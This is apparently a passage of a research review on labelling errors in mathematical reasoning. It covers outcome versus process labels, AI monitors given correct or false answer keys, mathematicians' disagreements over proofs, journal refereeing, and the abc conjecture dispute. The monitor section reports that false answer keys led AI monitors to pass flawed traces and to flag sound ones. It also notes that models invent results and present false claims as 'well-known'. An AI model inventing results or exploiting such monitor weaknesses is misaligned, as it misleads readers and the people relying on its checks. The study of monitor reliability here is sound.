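Graders agreed on calculation errors only 70.4 percent of the time, although a calculation is normally either right or wrong. One grader may have missed the mistake, or the two may have classified it differently. Clearer categories can help graders classify mistakes consistently. For *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, three experts read 137 wrong answers and assigned each to the first category that applied in an ordered list of six. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.912. The order settled which category to use when several fitted, but the problems were also very different from research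 mathematics.

Schmitt and colleagues examined the disagreements over progress and found that in some cases the second grader had marked a solution incorrect because they didn't know that a result cited by the AI existed and applied to the problem. The graders' suspicion was understandable, because models also invent results and often present false claims as "well-known". A grader can't tell these cases apart without knowing the literature or searching it. In a first-error task, the same gap in knowledge would lead an annotator to mark a valid citation as the first error and stop before reaching any real mistake.

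Schmitt and colleagues expect this to happen less often in the main evaluation, because the person who wrote a question usually knows its field better than a second person grading the answer. This seems right, but that expertise also makes the main grades hard to check, since few people know the subject equally well. Algebraic geometry is the benchmark's largest topic, so the agreement rates may not hold for other fields.

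### Right answers with flawed reasoning

In all three comparisons, agreement on the final answer was at least 93 percent. Outcome labels are also much cheaper than process labels, but they don't reliably show whether a solution is sound, as the solutions that Zheng and colleagues collected demonstrate.

| Source of problems | Right-answer solutions with a flawed step | Share of right-answer solutions | Share of all flawed solutions that had the right answer |
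|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7 of 200 | 3.5% | 3% |
| MATH | 94 of 500 | 18.8% | 16% |
| OlympiadBench | 161 of 500 | 32.2% | 24% |
| Omni-MATH | 259 of 500 | 51.8% | 34% |

Outcome labels would have missed only 3 percent of the flawed solutions on grade-school problems, but a third of those on Omni-MATH. The percentages in the last column depend on the sample, which had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They would generally be higher for a model that usually gets the answer right, because more of its flawed solutions would end in correct answers. Among solutions with correct answers, the share containing errors rose with difficulty for every model that wrote them, so a few error-prone models don't explain the trend.

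Newer models make such errors too. In the physics study, outcome labels would have missed 24 of the 107 flawed traces, or 22 percent. Yeadon and colleagues warn that they could see the correct answers when they built their reference standard, which may have made subtle errors in these traces easier to miss. The true number could be higher.

Seven of the 24 traces contained a numerical or algebraic error that left the answer unchanged. In one, the model put the same wrong factor into two expressions, but the factor could only be 1 or −1, so it canceled when the model multiplied them. In another trace, the argument for the answer failed. The question asked how many values in a list were below 14, and the model wrongly concluded that two of them were equal. They were about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still right.

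Automated checks on other recent models also find errors behind right answers. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of AI models to look for defects in solutions to competition problems from 2026. The panel found an average of 0.99 defects per right-answer trace, including 0.17 that it considered fatal, compared with 4.86 and 2.31 per wrong-answer trace. At most 17 percent of right-answer traces therefore had a defect the panel considered fatal, since some may have had several. In *EngTrace*, a program found arithmetic slips in 0.6 to 14.3 percent of the correct answers from five leading models. The program can't detect a solution that states the wrong rule but calculates the right number.

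Outcome labels are also a poor measure of partial success. Schmitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between final-answer scores and human grades for the proofs on the 40 research problems that had both.

### How the answer affects AI monitors

Most annotation projects give experts the correct answer, which might help them check the reasoning or might only show them that an error exists. Yeadon and colleagues tested this with eight AI monitors. Each monitor read the traces without the answer, then with an unverified answer, and then with an answer the prompt described as known to be correct. The last prompt also warned that a solution can reach the right answer despite an earlier mistake.

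Giving the monitors the known answer raised their average detection rate on wrong-answer traces by 29.9 percentage points. On the 24 right-answer traces with flawed reasoning, the rate fell by 8.3 points, or about two traces per monitor. The 95 percent interval for that change runs from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0. The study gives no evidence that the answer helped with these traces, but there are too few of them to establish that it hurt.

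The monitors also located more errors when they had the answer. The table shows where they placed the first error in the 107 flawed traces.

| Monitor's result | Without the answer | With the known answer |
|---|---|---|
| no error located | 38.3% | 16.5% |
| before the true first error | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| at the right step | 26.1% | 37.8% |
| after the true first error | 20.9% | 34.7% |

Most of the improvement came from noticing more errors. When monitors named a step, they chose the right one 42 percent of the time without the answer and 45 percent with it. Late placements rose more than correct ones. This could be because monitors worked backward from a wrong conclusion and stopped at a consequence of the first error, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

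Monitors may have located errors better on the 19 traces where the physicist, the AI debate and the final standard agreed, which probably have clearer errors than the rest. On these traces, the monitors found the right step 38.2 percent of the time without the answer and 63.2 percent with it.

The strongest evidence that monitors relied on the answer comes from giving seven of them false ones. For 82 flawed traces, the researchers replaced the correct answer with the trace's own wrong answer and still described it as known to be correct. Detection was 65.9 points lower than with the correct answer and 38.9 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact step without being given an answer. Given the false answer, the monitor passed the trace in 98 of those cases, compared with two when given the correct answer.

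The researchers also gave the monitors a false answer that conflicted with a sound trace, and the share of sound traces flagged as faulty rose by 58 percentage points. In 83 percent of the newly flagged traces, the monitor placed the error at a step in the middle of the reasoning rather than at the conclusion. A wrong answer key can therefore lead a monitor to report an error at a specific, plausible step where there is none.

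False answers misled even the better monitors. Claude Fable 5 detected 83.3 percent of the flawed traces when given no answer, but only 19.2 percent when given a false answer that matched the traces' conclusions. AI graders made similar mistakes in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), sometimes giving correct student work almost no marks when researchers supplied a deliberately false solution.

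A worked solution may help more than a bare answer. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, used only wrong solutions, so the models only had to locate an error known to be there. A reference solution raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 54.5 to 63.6 percent on grade-school problems and from 39.3 to 43.7 percent on harder ones. Five of the six models tested improved on both sets. Rewriting the reference to follow the faulty solution's method usually helped further, probably because the two became easier to compare step by step. All six models are older, but the result suggests a worked solution can help with localization itself.

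In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four newer models only the correct answer. Each model's accuracy at finding the first error changed by about one percentage point. In their wider comparison of error detection, only one of 12 differences was statistically significant. Some of the errors in their test were merely redundant steps, and knowing the answer would do little to help find those.

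### Whether the answer helps people

No experiment appears to have compared how well human annotators locate the first error with and without the answer. The annotators for Zheng and colleagues and for *GRACE* had reference solutions, but neither project had a comparison group without them.

The closest human evidence comes from medicine. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) tested 62 supervisors of trainee doctors. Each supervisor read six invented cases in which a trainee failed to consider a second plausible diagnosis. In one case, the trainee treated shortness of breath as pneumonia without checking for a blood clot in the lung. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the patient recovered or came to harm.

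Supervisors gave the same reasoning an average of 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, on a Dutch scale where 6 is the pass mark. They also wrote more criticism after bad outcomes, and 97 percent of their comments concerned the trainee's process, not the result. The AI monitors with a conflicting answer likewise found more fault with unchanged reasoning. Van Sassen and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Zwaan and others, in which doctors identified twice as many errors in the same diagnostic process when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

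The effect may depend on how clear the quality of the reasoning is. In *Using case vignettes*, 191 doctors, most of them in emergency medicine, judged care in four cases with different outcomes. In three cases, they rated the care lower after a bad outcome. The outcome made no difference in the fourth, which the researchers had designed as an example of excellent care. These medical studies measured ratings or counts of errors, so they can't show whether an outcome changes which step an annotator picks.

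In experiments on logic, people also accept invalid arguments more often when the conclusion is believable. The argument "All flowers have petals. All roses have petals. Therefore, all roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow, because other things might have petals too. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes a classic experiment in which people accepted 92 percent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but 8 percent of those with unbelievable ones.

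Trippas and colleagues analyzed 22 studies with 993 participants. They found that believable conclusions made people more willing to accept an argument but generally didn't change how well they distinguished valid arguments from invalid ones. The AI monitors showed a similar pattern on traces that reached the right answer. When given the known answer, they accepted more of both the sound and the flawed traces, but their balanced accuracy rose only from 0.586 to 0.597.

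If expert annotators respond similarly, knowing the answer will make them more suspicious of traces that end in a wrong answer and more trusting of traces that end in a right one, without making them much better at checking either. But a short logic puzzle differs greatly from a physics derivation, where knowing the answer can suggest a calculation to test. Only an experiment on annotation itself could show which effect is larger.

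One compromise is to have annotators label the trace first, then show them the answer and record any revision. When Yeadon and colleagues tried this with AI monitors, the exact localization rate was 41.8 percent, the highest in any condition. But after seeing the answer, the monitors also withdrew some correct objections to traces that had reached the right answer, so projects using this method should keep both the original and revised labels.

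## Experiments in which mathematicians mark the same proof

Researchers in mathematics education have studied how people judge proofs since well before companies hired experts to label AI solutions. Some assumed that mathematicians nearly always agree. Selden and Selden wrote in 2003 of mathematicians' "remarkably uniform agreement", but they had tested how undergraduates read proofs, not mathematicians. Later experiments tested mathematicians and found disagreements. These experiments mostly used proofs of ten lines or fewer, so the proofs' length can't explain the disagreements.

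### Six short proofs

Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), gave six proofs to 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University. Participants read each proof on a screen for as long as they liked, judged it valid or invalid, and rated their confidence. The first four proofs were all of the theorem that if n² is divisible by 3, so is n. Participants were told that students had written these four and that the other two were submissions to a popular mathematics journal.

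| Proof | Content | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Undergraduates who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | divisibility by 3, with several clear mistakes | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | divisibility by 3, by contradiction | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | divisibility by 3, with a gap | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | divisibility by 3, assuming what it should prove | 0 | 11 |
| 5 | the integral of 1/x is ln x + c | 6 | 11 |
| 6 | infinitely many primes have the form 4k + 1 | 0 | 8 |

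The mathematicians agreed unanimously on three of the proofs. On each of the other three, two mathematicians chosen at random would have agreed 45 to 47 percent of the time, no better than tossing coins. Over all six proofs, the mathematicians' pairwise agreement was 73 percent and their kappa was about 0.29, compared with about 0.02 for the undergraduates. Expertise clearly helped, but the mathematicians' kappa depends heavily on the choice of proofs. It would have been much higher if more of the flawed proofs had been like the sixth and fewer like the third.

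Proof 6 contains a planted error. Its fifth line claims that every number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. All 12 mathematicians rejected the proof, as did 10 of the 18 undergraduates.

The split on Proof 2 is more surprising, because Selden and Selden had used it as their example of a valid proof. One mathematician who rejected it said that most of the ingredients were there but in the wrong order. Another reader could share this complaint about presentation and still call the proof valid.

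### The same gap, opposite verdicts

Proof 3 is a clearer example of how experts can see the same thing and give different labels. It starts from n² = 3x, which is rewritten as n·n = 3x, and its fourth line states that 3 divides n. This follows from a standard theorem that if a prime number divides a product, it divides one of the factors, but the proof doesn't mention the theorem.

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (2008), Weber had already asked eight mathematicians to think aloud while reading this proof and others. All eight noticed that the theorem would fill the gap. Five called the proof invalid, two called it valid, and one would not decide without knowing whether the student's class had covered the theorem. One of the five reasoned that the exercise would be pointless if the class already knew the theorem, so the student couldn't have been entitled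 to use it.

If Weber had asked the mathematicians for the first error, they would probably have given five marks on line 4, two answers of "no error" and one blank. They agreed on which step was doubtful but not on whether it counted as an error. In the physics pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, by contrast, annotators agreed much more often that a trace contained an error than on where the error was. Telling the mathematicians what the student could assume would probably have helped, but asking them to read more carefully would not have.

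Proof 5 is harder to label because it raises several doubts. It takes the usual formula for the integral of x^k, which fails at k = −1, and rearranges the constant so that the result approaches ln x as k approaches −1. One of Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians asked how the author had defined the logarithm and the exponential function, since courses often define the logarithm by this very integral. Another objected to the line that appeals to "properties of e". A strict reader could also object at the end that the proof passes a limit through an integral without justifying it. Two people who both call this proof invalid could therefore mark different lines.

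### Oversights and standards

Inglis and Alcock saw two possible explanations for the disagreement. Some mathematicians may have missed problems that others noticed, or the mathematicians may have had different standards of validity. If the cause was oversight, Inglis and Alcock expected a mathematician who had accepted a proof to change their mind quickly after talking to one who had rejected it.

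In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians to judge the same purported proof in undergraduate calculus. The verdicts differed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof. The researchers then gave participants a reason that other mathematicians had raised for rejecting it. Those who had accepted the proof usually kept their verdict.

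This is good evidence that standards differ, but it isn't conclusive, because people also tend to defend a judgment they have just made. The study used only one argument, so it can't show how often such disputes arise.

The participants who rejected the proof were more confident than those who accepted it. One likely reason is that a person who rejects a proof can point to a specific flaw, while a person who accepts it has only failed to find one. An annotation project that settled disputes in favor of the more confident annotator would tend to adopt the stricter standard, regardless of its written rules.

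The judges for the Open Proof Corpus disagreed mainly because one of them had overlooked an error. They graded competition proofs under shared rules, whereas the mathematicians in these experiments read short proofs and had no rules about gaps. The two findings are compatible, because shared rules can remove some differences in standards and short proofs give readers fewer chances to overlook an error.

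### Typical and unusual proofs

Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found much more agreement. They asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments qualified as proofs. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2019) report the figures in a review of earlier work in *What do mathematicians mean by proof?*. More than 98 percent of the mathematicians agreed on each of three arguments, accepting two typical textbook proofs and rejecting an argument that relied only on examples. But 62 percent accepted a computer-assisted proof, and 39 percent a purely visual one.

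At those rates, two randomly chosen mathematicians would agree about 53 percent of the time on the computer-assisted proof and 52 percent on the visual one. They would agree at least 96 percent of the time on each of the other three. The mathematicians knew that many colleagues might judge the unusual proofs differently.

These results are consistent with the 2013 study if mathematicians agree on which inferences need no further defense in ordinary proofs, but not on where the limits lie. Readers of the visual proof have to decide whether a picture can justify an inference, and readers of Proof 3 have to decide whether a student may use a theorem without naming it. In both cases, they can agree that the theorem is true and still disagree about what the author has to show.

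Proof 2 doesn't fit this explanation well. It uses contradiction, a standard method, yet five of 12 mathematicians rejected it. Chance may explain some of this, since five out of 12 is compatible with a true rejection rate of about 15 to 72 percent. Only one of Weber's eight mathematicians rejected the same proof, because of its awkward opening lines. The proof was also written more roughly than a textbook proof, which may matter.

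Mathematicians agree more about what a proof is in general. Davies, Alcock and Jones collected explanations of proof, each at most 40 words long, from 45 mathematicians and 130 undergraduates. Another 29 mathematicians then compared the explanations in pairs and chose the better one each time. When the researchers split these judges at random into two groups and scored the explanations separately for each group, the two sets of scores had a typical correlation of 0.68. For ten judges who had not studied mathematics past the age of 16, the correlation was 0.39. Two individual mathematicians would probably agree less closely than the two groups did. Agreeing on a good description also doesn't settle hard cases, because two people can both say that a proof must derive its conclusion from accepted facts and still disagree about which facts a first-year student may treat as accepted.

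Mathematicians can also differ over how rigorous a polished proof is. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) had 112 mathematicians rate a published geometry proof, and their ratings of its precision varied widely.

### The supposed author

Mathematicians can judge the same proof differently depending on who they think wrote it. For *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (2021), Davies, Miller and Infante interviewed nine mathematicians at an American university. They prepared three short proofs that left out some details, such as what a newly introduced variable stood for. The interviewers first said that a colleague had presented each proof in a lecture, and later said that a student had written the same text.

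Most of the mathematicians accepted the proofs when they read them as a colleague's work, but were more critical when they read them as a student's. Several thought the gaps in the colleague's version were harmless, or even useful because they would make students think. One said she read that version assuming it was correct, and that if she had found a mistake, she would have wondered whether the student's lecture notes were wrong.

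The experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Everyone saw the colleague's version first, and asking people about the same text again under a new name encourages them to answer differently. The questions also changed. Both rounds asked whether the proof was correct, but the first also asked whether it was suited to teaching, and the second asked how many points out of ten it deserved. A cleaner test would give each reader only one version, chosen at random.

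Similarly, six of the eight mathematicians Weber interviewed said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's. Three said students should have less leeway in what they leave out. Four said they were more likely to assume a dubious step was wrong if a student had written it. One of them explained that giving every student the benefit of the doubt would make grading endless.

A rule can set how much an author may leave out, but a reader's suspicion is harder to control because it affects how long they look for a justification before giving up. A suspicious reader may mark a valid but unfamiliar step as the first error, while a trusting one may accept a false step. Some annotators will read a language model's solution as if a weak student had written it, and others as if it came from a capable colleague. INSAIT partly settles this in its guide for grading AI proofs by telling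 graders not to assume that the model could fill in a step it calls trivial.

Mathematicians sometimes hold students to a lower standard, however. Davies and colleagues cite interviews by Lew and Mejía-Ramos in which mathematicians expected more rigor from textbooks than from student work. They also report Weber and Czocher's finding that mathematicians tolerate gaps less in a proof meant to establish a new result than in one that appears in an expository journal for recreation. Annotation rules could therefore state a proof's purpose and intended reader as well as its author.

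### How mathematicians check a line

Weber also recorded 225 occasions, across all the proofs, on which a mathematician read a claim that could be judged true or false in context. The mathematicians accepted the claim immediately without comment on 122 of these occasions, rejected it on 20, and couldn't decide on six. On the other 77, they were unsure at first but then found a reason to accept it.

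| Reason for accepting a claim after initial doubt | Cases |
|---|---|
| wrote or stated a short proof of it | 15 |
| gave an informal argument | 33 |
| tried examples | 19 |
| other reasons | 10 |

In about a quarter of these cases, examples were enough to convince the mathematician. One mathematician wondered whether every positive whole number is a power of two times an odd number, tried several numbers, and moved on. In seven of the 19 cases, the example revealed a general reason why the claim had to be true. But in two cases the reader accepted a general claim after checking a single example.

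Testing a claim on examples is fast, and experts choose their examples with some care, but the method can miss a false claim. The false claim in Proof 6 is true of 5, 13 and 17, so a reader who tried only those numbers would accept it. All the mathematicians who gave Weber a verdict on that proof rejected it, but they might well have accepted a false claim whose smallest counterexample was in the thousands.

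None of the eight specialized in number theory, and some said that they would read differently in their own field. One who worked in analysis reported trusting intuition there but having to check every step in number theory. Another reported working carefully through proofs in combinatorics, but said they would probably just believe a published proof in an unfamiliar field. When a project assigns solutions outside annotators' specialties, some annotators may therefore check more carefully while others take more on trust.

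Mathematicians' accounts of how they read can be wrong, though. Several of Weber's participants said that they read a proof first for its overall structure and then for the details. Inglis and Alcock used an eye tracker to check. On average, their mathematicians first looked at the last line of a proof after half of their reading time had passed, much later than if they had skimmed the proof first. One mathematician said after the experiment that she usually skimmed a proof first, but her eye movements showed that she hadn't. The proofs may have been too short to need an overview, so mathematicians may still skim longer ones.

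The eye tracker also showed that the mathematicians moved their gaze between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the undergraduates, and most of the additional movements were between neighboring lines. In Proof 6, they looked back and forth between neighboring lines more often when the second line needed support from the first than when it didn't, and this difference was larger for them than for the undergraduates. Inglis and Alcock interpret this as a search for the unstated reason that connects two lines. This habit suits a nine-line proof, but a step in a long AI solution may depend on something several pages earlier, and comparing neighboring lines would not reveal an error in that connection.

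### Marks, verdicts and locations

University teachers usually give proofs a mark, which reveals even less about the position of an error than a verdict does. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs* (Moore, 2016), four mathematicians gave six student proofs marks out of ten. According to Davies and colleagues, Moore's participants often considered how well the student seemed to understand the subject, as well as the written text. When Davies and colleagues interviewed nine mathematicians themselves, three said that they would forgive gaps in an exam that they would penalize in homework. Two graders who both give a proof seven points may therefore have noticed different flaws, or the same flaw but different signs of understanding.

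| Study | Mathematicians | Texts | Judgment collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber | 8 | up to 8 proofs | verdict, with spoken reasoning about individual claims |
| Inglis and Alcock | 12 | 6 proofs | verdict and confidence, with some spoken reasons |
| Inglis and colleagues | 109 | 1 proof | verdict and confidence, then reaction to an objection |
| Moore | 4 | 6 student proofs | mark out of ten |
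| Weber and Czocher | 94 | 5 arguments | whether each argument is a proof |
| Davies, Miller and Infante | 9 | 3 proofs, each in two versions | correctness and, for student work, a mark out of ten |

Only Weber followed the judgments claim by claim, and Weber didn't calculate how often two mathematicians objected to the same claim. The experiments are therefore evidence about error detection and standards of rigor, but they don't show how often mathematicians would agree on the first error, even in the proofs that everyone rejected.

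Proof 4 shows why a unanimous verdict doesn't settle this. In outline, its four lines are:

1. Let n² be a multiple of 3.
2. Then n = 3m for some positive integer m.
3. So n² = 9m².
4. This equals 3m times 3m, so m is a multiple of 3.

Line 2 states what the proof is supposed to show, and one of Weber's mathematicians rejected the proof there for assuming its conclusion. But line 2 is true, and it follows from line 1 by the same theorem about primes that would fill the gap in Proof 3. A reader who lets the student use that theorem could accept line 2 and continue to line 4, which is false because m = 1 when n = 3. All 12 of Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians called the proof invalid, but an objection to either line would have led to that verdict.

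## How referees check proofs for journals

The mathematicians in those experiments read proofs a few lines long and little depended on their verdicts, whereas a journal referee may get 50 pages of new mathematics that other people will build on. Refereeing is the closest mathematics comes to routine expert checking of long reasoning, but referees decide whether a paper is probably right, which is a different task from finding its first error.

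### One reader, one verdict

Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, interviewed 95 people about refereeing, of whom 87 edited mathematics journals and eight worked for publishers. The interviewees also shared 100 technical reports on correctness, 120 short opinions on importance, and 50 emails. The sample leans toward prestigious journals. The editors talked about journals in the top two grades of a four-grade Australian ranking 78 times and journals in the bottom two 27 times.

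At the most prestigious journals, senior mathematicians often give a quick opinion first on how important the result is. If they like it, the editor asks someone else, often younger, to check the proof. Interviewees said that refereeing a paper took them eight to ten hours on average, but one didn't consider 50 hours unusual, and another remembered doing nothing else for about six weeks.

Checking a proof is slow, so editors usually ask for only one report on correctness. One editor called a second report a waste of time. Editors also tend to regard correctness as objective, but the split verdicts on Proofs 2, 3 and 5 in the previous section suggest that a second reader would sometimes disagree. With one report per paper, journals produce almost no data on how often referees agree. Top journals ask for more reports on especially notable results. If a paper combines several subfields, an editor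 may find a referee for each, but those referees may concentrate on different parts.

Editors expect referees to convince themselves that a paper is likely to be correct. Some referees certify in their reports that everything is right, while others admit that they didn't check every detail. An editor who has already held a paper for months may accept a thin report rather than start again.

Two surveys that Greiffenhagen summarizes also found that referees have no standard procedure. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove asked 13 editors in 2010. Only half expected referees to check every detail of a proof, and about half thought that referees did these checks well. With so few editors, the true share could easily be anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters. Mejia-Ramos and Weber surveyed 54 mathematicians in 2014, who disagreed about whether to check every detail and whether to trust certain authors.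 An annotation project that hires mathematicians without telling them how to read will probably get a similar mixture of habits.

### Reading where the proof might fail

Many of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said they don't read a paper line by line. They work out the structure of the proof, look for the steps they wouldn't know how to do themselves, and spend their time on those. One described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, knowing from earlier work on the problem that the difficulty had to be there. Another read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and simply believed the second part because it was plausible. Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians and found the same pattern. They compared results with what they already knew and checked the surprising ones in detail.

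Referees also read closely when something looks suspicious. A theorem may seem too strong for the author's techniques, or the level of detail may suddenly drop. An expert can therefore be fairly sure that a proof fails before finding out where.

Referees also check less when the author's earlier papers have held up, and more when the author is a new PhD or has a reputation for sloppy work. They extend this trust only to subjects the author knows well. The trust is reasonable partly because an author who publishes a false proof may suffer for it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on computer-checked proof, pointed out in Fortune (2026) that language models bridge gaps with plausible filler and have no reputation to lose. An annotator therefore has less reason to trust a model's trace than a referee has to trust an established colleague.

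Selective reading works for judging a whole paper, because one fatal error anywhere is enough to reject it. Labeling the first error also requires establishing that every earlier step is sound. If an annotator opens a 30-step trace at step 18 and finds a definite error there, 18 is the right label only if the first 17 steps contain no errors. If each of those steps independently has a 2 percent chance of containing an error, the label has about a 71 percent chance of being right. The annotator can go back and check them, but then selective reading saves only the time it would take to read steps 19 to 30.

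Small errors are likely to survive in the parts that referees skim. Greiffenhagen found that reports almost always end with a list of typos and trivial mistakes, sometimes several pages long. If every false statement counts as an error, the first error in a good paper might well come from such a list. A referee who skips the routine parts may miss some of these mistakes without affecting the verdict, but an annotator who misses the first one gets the label wrong.

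Expertise can lead referees to check less of a proof. One interviewee said that older referees who see how to prove a lemma (a minor result used in the main proof) tend to move on without reading the author's proof. They have confirmed that the lemma is true, which is enough for the main theorem. An annotator who did the same would miss a faulty proof of a true lemma.

### Gaps and questions to the author

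Referees rarely find a mistake that destroys a proof. More often they reach a step they can't follow. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees called a gap the natural type of mistake, because an author who could see the mistake would have removed it.

Don Fallis classifies gaps in proofs by what the author did, as Aberdein explains in *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics*. In an enthymematic gap, the author worked out the missing steps but left them out for the reader's convenience. In an untraversed gap, the author never checked all the missing steps. In an inferential gap, the conclusion doesn't follow in the way the author had in mind, which is always a mistake. Andersen concluded from interviews that published proofs may contain quite a few gaps that no mathematician has ever worked through, but that these are mostly harmless.

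All three can look the same on the page, so a referee asks the author. In some of the reports Greiffenhagen collected, the referee points out a gap in a proof and admits to not knowing how serious it is. The author can often supply the missing detail. One referee wrote in the second round of review, "I'm not sure why I objected to this proof before!" If that referee had been annotating a trace, the first-round objection would have become the label.

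The same kind of question can uncover a real error. While refereeing Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Nick Katz frequently emailed Wiles about steps that needed explaining. Wiles answered easily until one question exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had earlier attended Wiles's lectures on the proof without noticing the flaw.

Annotators have to label a fixed trace, without the exchange that referees have with authors. They can ask the model to explain a doubtful step, but the model may produce a sound argument for something it originally guessed. A journal can accept a proof that has been improved in this way, but the annotator still has to label the original trace. It would help if annotators could record that they couldn't follow a step, along with the question they would have asked, instead of having to call it right or wrong.

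Even the exchange with the author sometimes fails. One interviewee and a colleague spent several weeks on a paper they both believed was wrong without finding a mistake. Another editor couldn't get anyone to give an opinion on a paper, and eventually learned at a party that specialists doubted the result but couldn't find a mistake in the proof.

### Errors found after publication

None of this evidence shows how often referees miss errors. Most of Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought that serious mistakes in published papers were rare, but they could only judge from the mistakes that had been found. Mistakes are usually found when someone tries to use a result, and often by the author. One interviewee discovered a fatal mistake in their own paper when it was already in page proofs, after the referee had approved it. The theorem was true, and someone else proved it two years later.

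If nobody uses a paper, its errors may remain indefinitely. In 1935, Lecat listed 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians, but a list of known errors doesn't reveal how many others went unnoticed. Interviews record what people believe they do, and Inglis and Alcock found by tracking eye movements that mathematicians can be wrong about how they read. Measuring how often referees miss errors would require papers with errors known to the researchers but not to the referees.

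### The abc conjecture

Experts have argued for years about a single place in a proposed proof of the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns equations a + b = c in which the three positive whole numbers share no prime factor. Let d be the product of all the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is larger than c. For 5 + 16 = 21, d is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. An exception is 5 + 27 = 32, where d is only 30. The conjecture states that for any exponent greater than 1, only finitely many of these equations have c larger than d raised to that exponent.

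In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, totaling more than 500 pages, that were meant to prove the abc conjecture. They introduced what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. According to Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture*, three mathematicians separately wrote to Brian Conrad after a 2015 workshop to say that they had followed the papers until the proof of Corollary 3.12, in the third paper. At least two others got stuck there too.

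The readers' agreement on one position in such a long text is striking, but it is partly explained by the papers' structure. Corollary 3.12 is the only theorem in the two middle papers whose proof takes more than a few lines, so a careful reader would expect trouble there. The readers also agreed only that they couldn't follow the proof, and it wasn't clear whether the argument had a hole or needed a better explanation.

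Peter Scholze, one of the three, went to Kyoto with Jakob Stix in March 2018 and discussed the proof with Mochizuki for about a week. They left convinced that there was no proof. The corollary states an inequality between two volumes. Scholze and Stix describe these volumes as lying in different copies of the real numbers, linked in a circle. They argue that the unit of measurement depends on which way one goes around the circle, so the inequality compares the wrong quantities. Making the units consistent, they say, makes the inequality meaningless.

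Mochizuki replied that they had treated objects as identical when his theory keeps them distinct. Aberdein reports that Mochizuki agreed the theory they described was absurd but said it was completely different from his own. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the simplified argument fairly represents the original. Annotators face a small version of this problem whenever they restate a step in their own words before judging it.

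Mochizuki is the chief editor of the journal that accepted the papers in 2020, although a special committee without him handled them. The journal published them in 2021 with the proof of Corollary 3.12 broadly unchanged. Scholze then reviewed them for one of the two main reviewing services in mathematics and wrote that the argument was not a proof. An ally of Mochizuki reviewed them for the other service and didn't mention the objection. Aberdein considers the dispute a possible case of "deep disagreement", in which the parties share no principle that could settle it. Another vote among experts would mostly show how many are on each side.

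Two groups are now trying to write the disputed argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One is an international team that includes Yuichiro Hoshi, Mochizuki's colleague in the 2018 discussions. In its July 2026 interim report (Project LANA, 2026), the team places the problem in the passage from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. After five intensive meetings, it had narrowed the problem to whether two constructions give the same result once certain ambiguities are allowed. This is close to Scholze and Stix's objection but differs in several respects. The team says this part of the proof does not seem to be fully written, but it hasn't decided whether there is a real gap or whether it doesn't yet understand the proof well enough.

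Mochizuki leads the other effort. In *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), he describes the theory's logic as rather simple and values Lean mainly as a way to communicate it. In April 2026, his group's code for the final part of the argument was still only a skeleton. Project LANA found that the code contained many "black boxes", parts that the code takes as given. A computer check that a conclusion follows from these parts can't settle a dispute about the parts themselves.

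Complete code can settle a question quickly. In November 2026, the teams behind Lean certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its release. The proof was by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude. Raw Story's *The world will never be the same* (2026) reports that on December 7 Alpöge announced that he and a colleague had also used Claude to prove the abc conjecture. They released the statements of their results first, with the proofs to follow. A different proof of the conjecture doesn't show whether Corollary 3.12 follows from Mochizuki's argument, just as a correct final answer doesn't show that a reasoning trace is sound.

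### Referees for AI-written research

AI systems can now produce research proofs much faster than people can referee them. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February 2026 challenge that gave entrants one week to solve ten research-level questions with their models. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Refereeing each paper once, at eight to ten hours per report, would take one person about 5,800 to 7,200 hours, or three to four years of full-time work.

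Fewer than half of the papers came with Lean code. By mid-November, a sign error had led to the retraction of three of the others, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. Those three are less than 1 percent of the papers without code, but this isn't an estimate of how many are wrong, because it includes only errors found in about a month.

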